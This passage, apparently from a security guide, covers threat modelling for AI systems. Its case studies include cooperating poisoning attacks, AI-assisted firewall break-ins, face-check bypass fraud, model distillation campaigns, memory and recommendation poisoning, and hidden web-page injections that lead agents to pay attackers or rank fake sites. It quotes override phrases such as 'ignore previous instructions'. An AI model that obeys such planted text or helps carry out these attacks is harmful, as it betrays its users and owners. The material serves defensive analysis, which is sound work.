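Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attackers who work together, offer a more exact way to write all this down. They define a threat model as a tuple (an ordered list) of seven sets:

TM = (Obj, Role, Cap, Opt, K_M, I, K_D)

| Set | Question | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Obj (objective) | Which attack does the attacker want to carry out? | Nine, including evasion, poisoning, extraction and membership inference |
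| Role | What part does the attacker play in building or using the model? | Eight: someone who owns the data, prepares them for training, writes the code, supplies a starting model, trains the model, owns the result, runs it as a service, or queries it (the client) |
| Cap (capability) | Does the attacker break the rules of that role? | Honest-but-curious (follows the rules but uses everything visible) or malicious |
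| Opt (optimisation) | Does the attacker adjust later queries in light of earlier answers? | Adaptive or non-adaptive |
| K_M (knowledge of the model) | How much does the attacker know about the model, and how much of its output is visible? | From no access, through black-box and grey-box, to white-box |
| I (interaction) | How many queries can the attacker send? | None, one, a fixed number *k*, or unlimited |
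| K_D (knowledge of the data) | How far do the attacker's own data overlap with the training data, and are correct labels available for checking the attack? | From no access to full overlap, with or without labels |

Someone might use a hospital's public prediction tool to find out whether a neighbour's record was in its training data. The objective is membership inference, the role is client, and the capability is honest-but-curious, because asking the tool for a prediction breaks no rule. According to Duddu and colleagues, an attacker needs at least one query, a black-box model that returns only its final answer, and some similar data. More queries or more detailed output would make the attack more effective. From these entries, the hospital can see that a ban on misuse in its terms of service would not cover the simplest version of the attack.

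Two terms have narrower meanings here than usual. "Capability" means only whether the attacker follows the rules, not how able they are. "Adaptive" means only that the attacker learns from the model's answers, while many machine-learning papers use it for an attacker who knows the defence. Duddu and colleagues assume that every attacker knows the defence.

The tuple is precise enough to specify a test, but it leaves out information a team needs to decide which attackers to expect. It has no entry for an attacker's skill, and it accounts for money only to the extent that money buys queries. It also lists no separate role for someone who writes a web page that a finished model will read, although the design lets a team add one.

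### Two weak attackers

The formal description is most useful when attackers cooperate. Suppose several psychiatric clinics pool patient records to train a model that predicts readmission, then sell access to it. A clerk at one clinic can add records to the training set but can't use the finished model. A customer can query the model but has no access to its training data. The customer wants to know whether a certain politician was ever a patient, and knows enough about the politician to fill in a plausible record.

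Acting alone, the customer enters the politician's record and looks at the model's confidence in the true outcome, "not readmitted". Suppose that confidence would be 80% if the record was in the training data and 76% if it wasn't. The customer doesn't know either figure exactly, so the gap is too small to show whether the record was used. The clerk can't tell either, because the clerk can't see the other clinics' records or the model's answers.

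Now the clerk adds several copies of the politician's record with the false outcome "readmitted". If the real record is absent, the model has only the false copies to learn from, and its confidence in "not readmitted" might fall to 5%. If the real record is present, the model also learns from the true outcome, and its confidence might be 30%. The false copies make these two cases much easier for the customer to tell apart. The percentages are invented, but the mechanism is well established. Duddu and colleagues collected 28 papers in which poisoning affects a later attack on the finished model, including several on membership inference.

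They also tested new combinations. In one, the first attacker copies a face-analysis model by querying it. The second tries to tell whether one sex made up 47.5% or 52.5% of the model's training photographs, by training practice models on each mix and learning how they differ. With practice models built independently, the second attacker chose correctly 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. With practice models copied from the target, accuracy rose to 98.5%, or 96.5% if the copies had a different internal design. The 55% result varied considerably between runs, but far too little to explain the gain.

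Both of these attackers are customers, so one patient customer could do the whole job. Two might still prefer to split it, since one can use the answers the other has paid for. The clerk and the customer have to cooperate, because each has something the other's position doesn't provide.

Some combinations don't help. In another experiment, poisoning a model made copies of it worse. On a set of images in 100 classes, agreement between the copy's answers and the original's fell from about 67% to 40%. The poisoning was not subtle, since it also cut the original's accuracy from 62% to 34%. A strong attacker may not need a partner either, since someone who can read the model's parameters gains nothing from a partner's imperfect copy.

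These are laboratory results. Duddu and colleagues' examples of real cooperation between attackers come from other kinds of crime, such as markets where one criminal sells stolen data and another uses it for identity theft. Even so, a team that considers each position separately could decide that the clerk and the customer are both harmless. Six positions make only 15 pairs, so it is practical to ask what each pair could do together.

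### Skill no longer follows identity

Foundjem and colleagues say that attacking a machine-learning system requires expertise in data science and machine learning, plus experience with exploits. Some attacks have never required that expertise, such as cropping the images on phishing pages. For ordinary break-ins, AI tools are now weakening the link between who attackers are and what they can do.

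Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic entering a company's network. The victims were ordinary organisations that had left a management page open to the internet with a weak password. The attacker used AI models throughout but did not attack any.

Amazon's investigators found the attacker's plans, tools and victim data on a publicly accessible server. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium and finds no known link to a state-backed group. The attacker made up for much of this lack of skill by using at least two commercial language models to write software and draw up step-by-step plans with expected success rates. The attacker once gave a model the complete layout of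 a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get into the remaining machines. So much custom software would normally suggest a well-funded team of developers, and an investigator without other evidence might have blamed one.

According to AWS, the attacker could not debug an exploit or improvise when a plan failed, and moved on to an easier target when one had patched its software. At the start of 2026, AI had therefore let this attacker go after many more targets without making the attacker much more skilled.

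Reports from later in the year suggest that this limit is weakening. In June, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a novice who breached 14 companies while AI agents did the work. In the September campaign against retailers, the agents chose each route of attack themselves as they probed the target, and the human typed only a few short prompts per company. Sela puts the average cost of a completed scan at $25.46 and the likely total for the campaign at $12,000 to $18,000.

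Sela does not rate that operator's skill, but some of the prompts, such as a question about whether a file upload could be used to run code, suggest more than a beginner's knowledge. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* that Gambit does not connect the campaign to any named group or country either. A retailer can still usefully describe the attacker as a stranger with about $15,000 and tools that run repeated attempts for hours, and a name would add little to that description.

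The shop's team should therefore assume that any stranger with a modest budget can competently carry out well-known attacks against many companies at once. It should also record when it made this assumption, because a January estimate of attackers' skill was already too low by September.

### Hard cases

A customer who gets the shop's assistant to write a rude poem about the shop for fun is an attacker under the definition, because they have deliberately made the system fail its owner. The definition is right not to require a serious motive, since the same wording might work on the refund program, and the next person to try it may want money. The poem belongs near the bottom of the list because it does so little harm.

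A researcher who breaks a copy of a model in a laboratory and publishes the method is not an attacker, because no system in use has failed. A researcher who tests the live system with the owner's permission is not an attacker either. But publication can change the threat model by reducing the skill that everyone else needs. The FortiGate attacker's plans referred to academic research on AI agents that hack. Publication also helps defenders. Protect AI's rules for malicious .keras files reached Hugging Face, for example, though for a time attackers could read about the flaw and still get past slower scanners. A researcher who extracts real customers' records without permission is an attacker, even if the purpose is to warn the public.

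Website owners sometimes add text meant for AI programs that collect or read their pages. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens an article on retail fraud by advising readers not to give the page to an AI agent. It then tells any agent that reads the page anyway not to follow the malicious commands quoted as examples. Unit 42 is not an attacker, because its instruction to somebody else's model protects that model's user.

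If a site owner hides text to make scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) collect nonsense, the scraper's operator should list the site owner as an attacker, in the position of an author of content or a data contributor. This label is not a moral judgement, since the site owner may be defending work that the scraper has no right to take. The site owner could list the scraper's operator as the attacker in their own threat model.

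A model that deletes files or deceives its user without outside interference is not an attacker under this definition, because it is neither a person nor an organisation. The team should record such behaviour separately as a safety hazard, even though some controls against attackers, such as limited permissions, also reduce the harm it causes.

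## Financial motives

A list of everyone who could attack a system is usually too long to be much use, and a team can shorten it by asking who would make money. An attacker who wants money has a reason to attack if the expected gain is positive:

expected gain = *p* × *V* − *C*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the payoff to the attacker, and *C* is the cost, which includes time, tools and the risk of punishment.

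Suppose someone tries to trick a shop's support assistant into paying a £400 refund. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, each is worth £4 on average. A person who could earn £15 an hour elsewhere gives up £2.50 by spending ten minutes typing an attempt, which leaves an average gain of £1.50. Someone else might pay £200 for a script that makes each attempt for 5p. The script brings in an average of £3.95 per attempt after running costs, so it pays for itself after 51 attempts if the shop hasn't closed the account by then.

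An attacker's payoff can be much smaller than the owner's loss. A thief might sell a stolen card number for £10 and leave the bank with a £500 bill. The team needs both figures, because the payoff affects whether anyone will attempt the theft and the loss affects how much it would matter.

Attackers don't always attack when the expected gain is positive, because they misjudge their chances and compare targets. The FortiGate attacker, for example, moved on to other targets when a victim had patched its software.

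There are at least four ways to make money from attacking a model:

| Method | Example with the shop |
|---|---|
| Get past a model that guards money | A customer talks the assistant into a false refund |
| Copy a model | A rival trains its own assistant on the answers |
| Steer what a model recommends | A heater maker plants text that makes the assistant favour its heaters |
| Use an agent's power to pay | A web page persuades a customer's shopping agent to send money to a stranger |

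### Getting past a model that guards money

Phishers who alter their pages to evade a detector use the first method. A larger example is a Chinese tax fraud that MITRE ATLAS includes as a case study. The tax authority uses official invoices to track payments, so a false invoice can support a claim for an expense that never existed. To issue invoices, the fraudsters needed shell companies, which have no real business. To register one, they had to get someone's face past a facial recognition model on a government platform.

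Lan (2021), in *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, a report for the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, gives a suspect's account of the method. The gang bought strangers' portraits and identity details for 30 yuan each (about $4.60). An app turned each portrait into a video of the person nodding, blinking and opening their mouth, the movements the platform used to rule out a still photograph. A modified phone then sent the video to the platform in place of the camera feed. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* lists the equipment as cheap customised phones, a modified version of Android and a virtual camera app. The gang beat a second face check in an app for electronic business licences, which let them use the licences as if they were authorised clerks.

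According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018. The prosecutors announced the case in January 2021 and valued the false invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million).

Later accounts treat this sum as money lost or stolen. A fact sheet from MITRE (2023) reports losses of over $77 million, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the pair collected $77 million. Both figures seem to be the face value of the invoices. Someone who sells false invoices normally keeps only a fee, and the South China Morning Post describes the proceeds as "millions of yuan".

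Even a small fee would have made the fraud very profitable. Lan reports that the gang's specialists charged between 25 and 300 yuan to beat one face check. At the top price, passing two checks for a shell company cost 600 yuan. At a hypothetical fee of 1% of the invoices' value, the gang would have made 5 million yuan, enough to pay for the checks on more than 8,000 shell companies.

Beating face checks was also a business. A seller offered Lan a modified phone for 1,650 yuan. A buyer who earned 300 yuan per check and spent 30 of it on the portrait would recover that after seven checks. Yuan (2021), in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, reports that the people who beat the checks in the tax case had also helped other customers get into payment, security and shopping apps, and ended up criminally liable for misusing personal data. A security company told Lan that employees were paying hackers 30 yuan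 a month to fool the face check that recorded their attendance at work.

Lan also describes researchers who unlocked 19 models of phone in 15 minutes by wearing specially patterned glasses. The fraudsters didn't need a technique this sophisticated, because their phone replaced the camera's picture with a video. A model that resisted patterned glasses would probably still have accepted the video, so the platform needed some way to tell whether it came from a real camera.

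Identity checks are still vulnerable to this kind of attack. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (SecurityBrief, 2025) describes a test in which the biometrics firm iProov used face-swapping tools and virtual camera software to pass a mobile identity check under a false name. iProov has a commercial interest in showing that such checks fail, but its method closely resembles the one used in the tax case.

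Most frauds of this kind are probably much smaller. The AI Incident Database describes a group that reportedly earned 200,000 yuan by getting past facial verification and selling the data this gave them access to. Four suspects were arrested after an investigation by police in Hangzhou.

The case of the man who fooled ID.me with wigs gives a better idea of the expected gain. PromptRiskDB reports that he filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefit, that dozens succeeded, and that he received at least $3.4 million. Federal prosecutors put the total at $2.5 million. Dividing either total by 180 gives *p* × *V* without an exact success rate. The average claim, including those that failed, brought in about $14,000 to $19,000, far more than the cost of a stolen identity and a wig.

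### Copying a model

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can do the same with a model it doesn't own by sending it many questions and training on the answers. The answers can replace training data that would have cost much more to produce.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of carrying out distillation attacks on its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

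| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts were for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that use tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and the use of tools |

Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which gave DeepSeek examples for training its own model to reason. Other prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades to train a model by rewarding its better attempts.

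Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the three companies bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

Each request could look harmless on its own. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly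 half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic describes this evidence without publishing the underlying records, and it uses the same announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. But other developers have made similar complaints. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mentions a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against Google's Gemini and an OpenAI memo to Congress about DeepSeek. The White House made the same allegation in a memo that ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported in April.

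On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed government account so far, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic named. They say the six companies took billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

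According to the agencies, the companies sent some requests directly to the developers' interfaces and others through cloud providers or aggregators, which offer many developers' models in one place and hide details about the user. A grey market of resellers called "transfer stations" got around the ban on Chinese customers. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, which made each answer cheaper. If a developer blocked one route, software switched the requests to another.

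The agencies recommend that US companies take three measures:

- **Detection:** look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage and subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest.
- **Altered answers:** subtly change the responses to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training.
- **Shared intelligence:** compare records across model developers, cloud providers and aggregators, since each may see only part of a campaign.

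Altered answers could harm honest customers whom a detector wrongly flags. The agencies report that the companies already check the quality of what they receive, so altered answers may not stop a careful distiller either.

Some of the agencies' claims are weaker than others. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development, but volume alone can't show how much of a model's ability came from it. They also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. Neither could have contributed to the original R1, released early that year, though later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain the entries.

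OpenAI followed with its own case on 30 September. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators wanted "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of how it works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. They manipulated their exchanges with the models so that the models reproduced this reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

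DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China has since warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

The expected gain explains why banning accounts has not stopped the campaigns. If an exchange cost 10 cents on average (an invented figure), MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost $1.3 million, which is modest for a company building a large model. *p* is close to 1 because the answers arrive as soon as the company pays for them. A ban removes only one of the distiller's thousands of accounts, and the answers already collected are still useful.

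Distillation is a much smaller threat to the shop. A rival could buy access to the same underlying model from the same supplier, so copying the assistant would save only the cost of the shop's extra training.

### When distillation is an attack

Fortune (2026) asked how to distinguish wrongdoing from standard industry practice. The accused companies often paid for the answers they used, and the three US agencies call distillation a legitimate technique. Many AI developers also trained their models on other people's writing without asking, and The Decoder was openly amused by their complaints about data theft.

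OpenAI defines "adversarial distillation" as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another. This definition depends mostly on the word "unauthorised", and the seller decides what that means. Breaching the seller's terms is a fairly weak reason to call something an attack, since a company could also use its terms to forbid criticism or unfavourable tests.

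Deception is a better reason, because someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names presumably expects the seller to refuse an honest request. Payment doesn't excuse this, since the seller agreed to a price for a different customer and a different use. Extracting reasoning that the seller withholds goes further, because that reasoning was never for sale.

Using a reseller is weaker evidence, because anyone in China who wants Claude needs one, even if only for help with their code. According to the agencies, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development as well as for distillation. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can download free from OpenAI, so training on its outputs involves no false account and no hidden reasoning.

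For a threat model, the alleged campaigns through fraudulent accounts count as attacks, because someone deliberately made the system fail its owner. As with the website owner who feeds nonsense to scrapers, calling them attacks doesn't settle who is morally right. A customer who breaches the terms by distilling the model under their own name belongs in the threat model too, since the owner may lose just as much. The owner can deal with that customer through a contract or a lawsuit, which is much harder against 20,000 false accounts.

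A distiller may not need an account. Martindale points out that companies can buy conversations other people have had with a model, which is harder to stop than questioning the model directly.

### Steering what a model recommends

A company can also profit by getting a model to recommend its products, without taking anything from the model. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that do this through an assistant's memory, which stores facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones.

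The usual tool is a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. The button links to the reader's own assistant, with a request already typed in. The reader expects a summary of the page, but the request also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores that instruction, it may treat it as the reader's own preference weeks later. Unlike training-data poisoning, this doesn't change the model's parameters.

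Microsoft researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some requests only asked the assistant to cite the company in future, while the most aggressive inserted whole advertisements into its memory.

A free package called CiteMET supplies ready-made code for the buttons, and sellers advertise such tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory". An attempt therefore costs almost nothing, and even a very low success rate can be profitable. If 10,000 people click a button, 5% of their assistants store the instruction, and 1% of those 500 people later buy something that earns the company £40, the company makes £200. A firm that sells cloud computing to large companies could earn far more from a single success.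 Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance director who signs a contract worth millions on the advice of an assistant with a planted memory.

These percentages are invented, because Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure sales. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported methods no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. The findings are good evidence that companies think the method is worth trying, but weaker evidence that it makes them money.

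Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that keeps showing ads its user never knowingly agreed to, and the comparison seems fair. A button labelled "Tell my assistant to prefer this shop" would be ordinary marketing, because the reader could refuse. But a hidden instruction makes the assistant fail its user, so a company that plants one is an attacker in the position of a content author, even if its main business is respectable.

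The planted trust can also help fraudsters who have no connection to the company. Many of the websites have comment sections or forums, and an assistant that has learned to treat a whole site as authoritative may give extra weight to a fraudster's comment there. Microsoft returned to the subject in June with *Guarding AI memory* (2026), which treats memory as an addition to the attack surface.

If the shop's assistant keeps no data between conversations, a planted memory can't affect it. A heater maker could still hide an instruction in a product review, but the instruction would work only when the assistant read that review.

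### Making an agent pay

An attacker who finds an agent with permission to spend money can try to make it pay them directly. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two sets of live web pages aimed at AI agents.

Attackers disguised one page as the documentation for a Python library and pushed it up the search results so that agents would find it. In hidden text, they told any agent working on a programming task that it had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to send the money to their cryptocurrency wallet. They placed these instructions off-screen or in metadata, which is information in a page's code that programs read and visitors don't see.

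Zscaler tested the page in a sandbox on its own agent, which it ran with 26 language models in turn. Four of them made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Mascellino reports no real victims.

If agents in general behaved like Zscaler's test group, each visit from an agent able to pay would earn the attacker an average of about 46 cents (4/26 × $3). But most agents that read documentation probably have no wallet. If one in 100 did, 1,000 visits would bring in less than $5, which might not justify the work of getting the page into the search results. But the attackers were also using the site to cheat human developers, so any money from agents was additional income. They could have asked for more than $3, but a larger payment is more likely to exceed a spending limit or require a person's approval.

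The second campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The attackers used hidden text to tell agents to treat the fake site as authoritative and rank it first, perhaps to bring the agents' users to it. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake site legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. No model did when Zscaler provided the real site as a reference.

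The sums at stake could grow quickly. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for attacks on agents, which would reduce the cost of each attempt. The payoff depends largely on how much owners let their agents spend without approval. An agent limited to $3 is hardly worth a criminal's time, but the same attack could be very profitable against one that can pay a $3,000 invoice.

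## Reputational and political motives

Threat models often label all attackers who want something other than money "reputational". The word has at least three meanings. One attacker wants to embarrass the owner, and another wants credit for breaking the system. A third wants something else, such as card numbers, and the owner's reputation suffers when the news gets out.

| Meaning | Likely attacker | Budget | The attack succeeds when |
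|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing the owner | Angry customers, trolls, campaigners | Minutes each, but possibly thousands of people | One shocking reply becomes public |
| Getting credit | Researchers, hobbyists, journalists | Days or weeks, and often real skill | Other people accept that the break is real and new |
| Reputation as an asset | Anyone | Whatever the real motive justifies | The attacker gets the money or data, even if nobody ever finds out |

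The last row describes a kind of harm, so reputation belongs in the asset inventory and the attacker's entry should give the real motive.

Attackers who want to embarrass a company and attackers who want credit for a discovery require different tests. If each attempt to make a shop's assistant insult its customers has only a 1% chance of success, 300 people who try once each still have about a 95% chance of getting at least one insult, which is enough for a screenshot. A forged screenshot might work nearly as well. Improving the model can't prevent forgery, but complete chat logs would help the shop disprove it. Someone who wants credit has little use for a forgery or a trick that hundreds of people already know. They may spend a week on a difficult attack and stop as soon as they can prove it works.

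### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American, on Twitter. Users sent it racist and sexist messages, and Tay began posting similar ones. Microsoft suspended the account after 16 hours, by which time Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

Users dictated many of Tay's offensive posts by telling it to "repeat after me," a simpler method than poisoning, although lists of poisoning attacks usually include Tay. Dictation doesn't explain all of the posts. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up.

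Each user needed only a free account and a few minutes to take part. Microsoft had expected some trouble, since Tay gave stock answers about certain sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. Users could avoid these answers by choosing other subjects.

Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small group. It deleted posts, apologised and withdrew Tay, then accidentally put it back online a week later during testing. Tay posted about drugs and got stuck repeating one message several times a second, so Microsoft withdrew it again. In December the company released a different chatbot, Zo.

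### Customer-service bots

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel company DPD, couldn't get its chatbot to tell him where his parcel was. BusinessLIVE (2024) reports that he then got it to tell a joke, write a poem about the failings of automated customer service, and swear. According to PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?*, one post about the exchange received 800,000 views in 24 hours.

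Beauchamp needed only a few minutes and no technical skill. DPD immediately disabled the AI part of its chat system, and said it had worked for years until an error occurred after a system update. If that explanation is right, even a thorough test before the update would have given false reassurance afterwards.

A month earlier, Chris Bakke had told the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything a customer said, however ridiculous. He got it to offer him a $70,000 car for $1 and announced the purchase on X under his own name. The post embarrassed the dealership and earned Bakke credit, so one attacker can have both motives. PYMNTS also mentions financial damage, but CX Foundation (2026) reports that the dealership did not honour the deal.

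Owners can be held to what their chatbots promise. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Moffatt, about a discount policy that didn't exist, and the airline refused to honour it. The airline told a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity (University of Sydney, 2026), but the tribunal rejected this and Moffatt won. A court might well treat Bakke's case differently, because he had told a chatbot to agree with him, whereas Moffatt had asked an honest question and believed the answer.

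A reputational motive can also be the attacker's wish for credit. In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews tricked Lena, Lenovo's support chatbot. CX Today's *3 Times Customer Chatbots Went Rogue* reports that a 400-character prompt could make Lena leak live session cookies, the small files that keep someone logged in. A thief could use such a cookie to get into an account without the password. Testing Lena only for swearing would not have revealed the leak. The researchers could gain credit just by showing that it was possible.

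An attack on a small British business seems to have been about money, with any harm to the business's reputation a by-product. According to a social media post discussed in Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a customer spent an hour persuading the company's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. At 80% the bot produced a coupon code, and the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the business cancelled.

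A company's reputation can also suffer without an attacker. CX Foundation (2026) reported in July that the support agent of the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap had given out misinformation. The company took the agent offline and fixed the cause, and was still deciding what role AI should have in customer support. In April, Facebook's support agent had invented a ticket number for a customer. System owners should record such failures as safety hazards, even though the headlines may closely resemble those about DPD.

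### Was there an attacker in the Grok case?

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change to the software around the model. The change was live for 16 hours and had restored old instructions telling Grok not to fear offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok therefore imitated extremist posts. xAI apologised and removed the instructions. Musk said Grok had been too compliant and too easy to manipulate.

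Musk's explanation suggests an attack, and some users did try to get offensive replies. They were attackers in the same sense as the people who dictated tweets to Tay. Other people contributed to the offensive replies without attacking Grok. An account with a Jewish-sounding surname mocked children who had died in floods in Texas, apparently to enrage human readers, and Grok answered with a remark about such surnames. The xAI staff responsible for the instructions were not attackers either, unless they meant Grok to fail.

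If no one had tried to cause trouble for the chatbots, Tay would probably have lasted longer, but Grok would probably still have failed, because its instructions told it to match the tone of posts on a site where extremists post every day. xAI's threat model should therefore have separate entries for the hazard the company created and the threat from users who exploit it.

An incident from May 2025 is easier to classify. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI reported that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's code review. That person was presumably an insider, and the change concerned a political topic, so a political motive is likely.

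### The Pravda network

An attacker with a political motive wants to change what people believe or how they vote. Unlike an attacker who wants to embarrass the system's owner, this attacker does best if nobody notices. For example, a chatbot that repeats a false claim to a few thousand people without drawing attention is more useful to this attacker than one that states the claim so blatantly that it makes the news.

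The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites attract few human readers, so researchers suggested that they are aimed at the software that collects text for language models, a practice they called "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, had spoken publicly of changing AI worldwide by spreading Russian narratives, but his remarks don't show that the network's operators had the same aim.

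In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. It asked each chatbot about 15 false claims that the network had spread, putting each claim in three ways, which gave 450 replies. About 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no answer. In 56 replies, the chatbot linked to the network's articles.

The 33% figure does not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter Russian propaganda, because NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to push and asked about each in three ways, only one of them neutral. Another version of the question assumed that the claim was true, and the third imitated someone who wanted help spreading it.

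Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found much lower rates. About 5% of replies repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable or disputed. Most of these references appeared in answers about subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered, so the researchers attribute them to data voids, topics on which a search finds few reliable sources.

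In grooming, the articles enter the training data and change the model's parameters, so the false claim may persist until the developer trains a new model. In a data void, a chatbot searches the web while answering and finds a Pravda article because there is little else on the subject. A few good articles could correct the answer within days. The links that NewsGuard counted fit the data-void explanation better, since a chatbot that links to a particular article has normally just retrieved it.

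A data void doesn't rule out an attacker, because someone could fill it on purpose. The network has published millions of articles on many subjects, so it will sometimes be the first to write about a rumour. The evidence suggests that the threat is real but narrower than the 33% figure implies, and a chatbot's owner should expect it mainly on obscure or very recent claims.

### What people hide in web pages

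The Pravda articles are meant to influence models through the claims they make. Other writers address commands to models, usually where human visitors won't see them. Three investigations published in 2026 searched for such commands and sorted them by aim.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague (2026), is the most detailed study of prompt injection on public web pages. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". People then checked the matches, partly in groups, to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of 24.8 million.

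The researchers added more examples from Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected computers. They found these by searching for the phrases directly, so the additions can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. The combined collection has 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. An instruction can count towards more than one aim.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
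| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal data or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots, for example by making them include a certain word | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

A few authors account for much of the collection. One website repeated 541 times a demand that models treat it as the authoritative source, more than a third of all the promotion. Nearly identical instructions to endlessly return a fixed piece of text appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. Perhaps a single operator or software package put them there, in which case the 1,018 copies of the joke are closer to one attacker than to a thousand in a threat model.

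Site operators placed 78% of the instructions on their own sites. Another 20% were in material supplied by others, such as job postings, and only 1.4% were in comments and other user contributions. Most of the writers were therefore probably not intruders, and many seem to have been site owners who object to AI companies collecting their pages.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models by asking the models to summarise the pages. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% when small models received the page as plain text, without the formatting that reveals hidden passages. The test did not include agents that could act on the pages' content.

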